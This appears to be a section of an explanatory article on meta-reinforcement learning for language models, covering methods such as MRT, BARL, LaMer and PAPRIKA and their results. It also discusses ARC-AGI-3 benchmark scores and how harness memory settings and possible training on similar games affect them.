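Demonstrations help to distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong belief about the task. In one pair of tasks, AdA had to fetch either a yellow cube on the right or a black cube on the left. Without help, it tended to go to the black cube even when it needed the yellow one. After a person guided it through one episode, it went to the yellow cube in the next. In another task, Spacer Tool, AdA still failed after a successful demonstration.

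## Language models on unseen multi-step problems

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on a finite set of problems, often mathematics questions with known answers, and people then use the models on other problems. In this training, the state is the text so far, each action adds more text, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The question is fully visible, but the model may not know which method or answer is right, like the agent in the guessing game, which could see the picture but was unsure of the label. A failed attempt rules out a method or answer, so the model should then try another. Its input includes what it has already written, which gives it the memory to do this. But, as in the guessing game, training may not teach it to change its approach after a mistake.

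### Rewarding progress

Many models write a long text before answering, in which they try several approaches. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divided this text into segments, starting a new one wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" marked a change of direction. As in meta-reinforcement learning, they treated the segments as episodes in one task, in which the way to the correct answer is hidden.

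To test whether a segment helped, they stopped the model at the end of the segment and made it answer immediately. Let $J_j$ be the chance that this answer is correct after $j$ segments, and $J^*_j$ the best chance that any fine-tuned version of the model could reach with the same number of segments. The cumulative regret is the sum of $J^*_j - J_j$ over the segments, so it stays small only if the model improves quickly.

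DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a model trained to reason at length. Its accuracy rose with each segment when it wrote 6 to 10 of them, but stopped rising and sometimes fell when it wrote 41 to 45. It would have done better to stop earlier, answer several times and take a majority vote.

The best possible chance $J^*_j$ is unknown, so Qu and colleagues could not minimise regret directly. Their method, MRT, instead adds a bonus for progress to the reward for the final answer:

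$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{final reward} + \alpha \sum_j (J_j - J_{j-1})\Big]$$

Suppose the chance of a correct answer starts at 0.2 and is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after the next three segments. Their bonuses are 0.3, 0 and 0.4. The second segment may have earned nothing because it repeated a failed attempt. A segment can earn a bonus without containing the right answer. In the hall with four cells, for example, the robot would earn a small bonus for finding a cell empty and a large one for reading the floor plan.

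Qu and colleagues compared MRT with GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Training problems | Before | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 919 from the AIME competition, 1989–2023 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
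| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,000 from NuminaMath | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

MRT's gain was two to three times GRPO's, but the gains differed by only about one percentage point. Both starting models had already been through extensive reasoning training, which left less room for improvement.

Longer answers do not explain the gain. Both methods produced about 5,000 tokens per answer during training, with MRT slightly below GRPO. GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT to reach the same accuracy. Penalising length made answers shorter but reduced DeepScaleR's average accuracy to 50.8.

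### Keeping several answers in play

MRT gives a bonus only for progress towards the correct answer. But a model that doesn't know the answer may need to pursue a plausible wrong one before it can rule it out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, therefore use a belief over several possible answers. Their method, BARL, has four steps:

1. The model writes five solutions to a training question. Their final answers and the correct answer are the candidates, and each candidate defines a possible task in which that answer is right.
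2. The program divides each solution into steps of 128 tokens and measures how much each step raised the model's probability of giving each candidate answer.
3. It calculates a weight for each candidate, which plays the role of the belief.
4. It averages the value of each step over the candidates, using these weights, and trains the model to make valuable steps more likely.

The weight of candidate $y_i$ is

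$$w_i \propto \pi(y_i \,|\, \text{text so far}) \times \prod_t e^{-\beta\,|r_t - r_{i,t}|}$$

Here $r_t$ is the rise in the probability of the correct answer at step $t$, $r_{i,t}$ is the rise for candidate $i$, and $\beta$ is 1 in the experiments. Suppose a step raises the model's probability of the wrong answer, 12, from 0.1 to 0.6 and leaves the correct answer, 15, at 0.2. The weight of 12 is $0.6 \times e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.36, and the weight of 15 is still 0.2. If the model keeps moving towards 12, the weight of 12 shrinks relative to the probability the model gives it, and moving to another answer becomes more valuable.

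The program needs the correct answer to compute $r_t$, so it can compute it only in training. At test time, the model gets no reward until it has finished, and it has to infer from its own text whether an approach has failed. This is harder than the guessing game, where the agent received feedback after every guess on whether that guess was right.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent which adapts in this way can do exponentially better than a memoryless one. Their example is a tree with $T$ left-or-right choices and a reward at one of its $2^T$ end points. An adaptive agent rules out each end point that fails, returns to the start and always finds the reward eventually. According to the proof, a memoryless agent finds it with probability $1/2^T$, which is about 0.001 for $T = 10$, but this counts only one descent. If the memoryless agent could also return to the start and chose at random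 each time, it would succeed with probability 0.63 within the 1,024 descents that the adaptive agent may need. As in the guessing game, much of the gap comes from comparing an agent that has memory with one whose policy never varies.

In a small experiment that illustrates the idea, an agent had to write the digit in its prompt three times in a row within 29 steps, just enough to write every three-digit group of 0s, 1s and 2s. The training prompts were 0 and 1, and the test prompt was 2. An agent given ordinary training learned to write 000 and 111 and failed the test. BARL's agent learned to try new groups until one worked, and it did well. But 222 was one of the candidate answers in its prior, so BARL had already given the agent credit for writing 222 during training.

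The main experiment trained three models on Big-Math, a large set of mathematics problems, and tested them on four other sets, from school questions to olympiad problems. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. "Progress" is a simplified version of MRT.

| Model | Before | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
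| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

For the two Qwen models, the progress bonus accounts for more than half of BARL's advantage over GRPO, and the belief over candidate answers adds only 0.6 or 0.7 points. For the Llama model, BARL's lead over GRPO is no larger than the variation between training runs.

With the smallest model, BARL was more accurate than GRPO with up to 50% fewer tokens, and more accurate than the progress method with up to 39% fewer, so longer outputs again don't explain the gain. The untrained model wrote self-correcting phrases more often than the BARL model but was right less often, so such phrases are a poor sign of useful exploration.

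Zhang and colleagues also found that BARL's steps had a higher value under the belief than GRPO's. They take this as evidence of better exploration, but BARL is trained to raise this value, so it would probably be higher even if the model had learned little about when to change its approach. Another of their tests better supports the general argument. When they limited GRPO's answers to 32 tokens, the model learned to skip the reasoning. It matched the training accuracy of the 1,024-token version, so the training score alone did not favour reasoning, but it did much worse on new problems.

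### A second and third attempt

If the environment reports failure, the model can use this information in its next attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language model to do this with a method called LaMer. Like RL², LaMer carries memory across episodes in the same task. The model gets up to three attempts. After each failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to the input for the next attempt along with a record of the earlier attempts.

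Training credits each action with the rewards that follow in the same attempt plus those from later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt in between. An action that fails in one attempt but leads to success in the next therefore earns credit. Training also covers the reflections, whose reward comes from the next attempt.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on text versions of three environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes to their targets and can see the whole board. In MineSweeper, the positions of the mines are hidden. In Webshop, the agent must find and buy a suitable product in an online shop while seeing only one page at a time. The baseline is GiGPO, the best of the four ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms they compared. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each training update.

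The table gives success rates in per cent. The "recovered" columns, calculated from these rates, show how many of the initially failed tasks the agent solved in its next two attempts.

| Environment | GiGPO, first attempt | Within three | Recovered | LaMer, first attempt | Within three | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 4 | 42.4 | 55.9 | 23 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 6 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 54 |
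| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 7 | 67.8 | 89.1 | 66 |

The GiGPO agent rarely solved a task after failing it once. In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer gave up some success on the first attempt to explore, and gained much more on later attempts. GiGPO is therefore the better choice in those two environments when only one attempt is allowed.

The improvement in Sokoban is interesting because the agent can see the whole board. It was uncertain only because it hadn't learned to solve every board, which is the kind of uncertainty the epistemic POMDP describes.

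LaMer's attempts were also more varied than GiGPO's, and variety alone makes a second attempt more likely to succeed. But the contents of the memory mattered too. LaMer solved 56.4% of Sokoban boards within three attempts when its memory held only reflections, which are short summaries of what went wrong, and 34.8% when it held only the record of earlier attempts. Reflections alone worked slightly better than the longer input containing both. They also did better than both together in MineSweeper (80.5% against 74.4%) and Webshop (92.8% against 89.1%). This suggests that LaMer does learn from its failures, although the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from variety.

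### Games left out of training

The mathematics tests and the three environments above contain new problems of a familiar kind. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether their method, PAPRIKA, can train a language model to gather information in a way that also works in a different kind of task.

The study built ten groups of text tasks and treated each task as a POMDP. In twenty questions, for example, the hidden part of the state is a secret word, and the agent should ask questions that divide the remaining possibilities evenly. With 16 equally likely words, a question that splits them in half always leaves 8, while guessing a single word usually leaves 15. The table describes four of the groups.

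| Group | What is hidden | Training tasks | Test tasks | Most turns allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | A word or topic | 1,499 | 367 | 20 |
| Wordle | A five-letter word | 1,515 | 800 | 6 |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code | 1,000 | 500 | 12 |
| Bandit | The arm with the highest average reward | 81 | 1 | 21 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made at least 20 attempts at each training task. For each task, Tajwar and colleagues paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the log of how many times more likely the new model is than the original to take the actions in attempt $h$. Training makes the following quantity large for the better attempt $h_w$ and the worse attempt $h_l$:

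$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(h_w) - \Delta(h_l)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A second term makes the better attempt itself more likely. The model learned from about 22,500 attempts in total. It never received a belief or the hidden information, so any inference about the task is implicit, as in RL².

Training on all ten groups raised the model's average success rate on new tasks by 47% of its original value. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues then trained the model on nine groups at a time and tested it on the one left out. When that was the bandit group, success on it rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. The model also improved on the other held-out groups in their main comparison, but hardly at all on Mastermind.

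When trained on all the groups, the model solved tasks in fewer turns than before, so longer interactions do not explain its success. Better inference may not explain all of it either, because practice in nine other games may teach the model to follow the answer format. In groups where a program runs the game, an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure.

LaMer also transferred to new kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues trained it on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text, and tested it on two others. It succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and in 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. These chores are similar to the training tasks, which included heating an object and moving a single one.

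### ARC-AGI-3

The experiments so far used small models. ARC-AGI-3 tests the most capable systems on a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The agent gets no instructions and has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it, so both the transitions and the reward are hidden.

People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Each level's score compares the agent with the second-best of ten first-time human players. It is the person's number of actions divided by the agent's, then squared and capped at 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how efficiently the agent learns by acting, much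 like regret.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of any frontier model, 0.37%, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8% by GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory management. EconoTimes (2026) still reported these two scores in late October.

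ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state. Astra seems to have inferred the hidden rules explicitly. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

### What the harness remembers

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and determines what the model receives at each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's memory. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

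If only its earlier reasoning is deleted, the model loses its conclusions about the rules but can in principle work them out again from the recorded moves, just as Bayes' rule can recover a belief from the full history. If the old moves are deleted too, the model has no record of that evidence except its notes.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reported only the combined score, so the test doesn't show which setting mattered more.

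Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory matters. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the other harness. The simplest explanation is that the model used much of the extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

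But lost information may not be the only cause of the 37-point gap between the best scores. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still available, so a harness that deletes it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to rely on short notes might do much better with the Standard harness.

The Standard harness is still the fairer basis for comparing companies' models, because it treats them alike. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every user but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Hand-made harnesses can be very misleading. With one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

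### Unseen games and unknown training data

ARC Prize keeps the games used for its official scores private, so the models probably haven't practised on those exact games. The games could still fall within the training distribution, because the format and 25 example games have been public since the release, and a company could generate thousands of similar games for training. A high score might then show that a model can identify a new game of a familiar type, as AdA did in XLand, or that it can handle new types of rule. The developers have not published their training tasks, so outsiders cannot tell which.

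The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports indirect evidence. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have relied mostly on its prior. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 to better logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

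The same problem affects the smaller studies. Tajwar and colleagues know exactly which games they left out of their own training, but Llama had previously learned from a vast amount of text, which very likely included discussions of Wordle, MineSweeper and bandits. Their comparison therefore shows that practice in nine games improves play in a tenth, but not that the model had no useful knowledge of the tenth beforehand.
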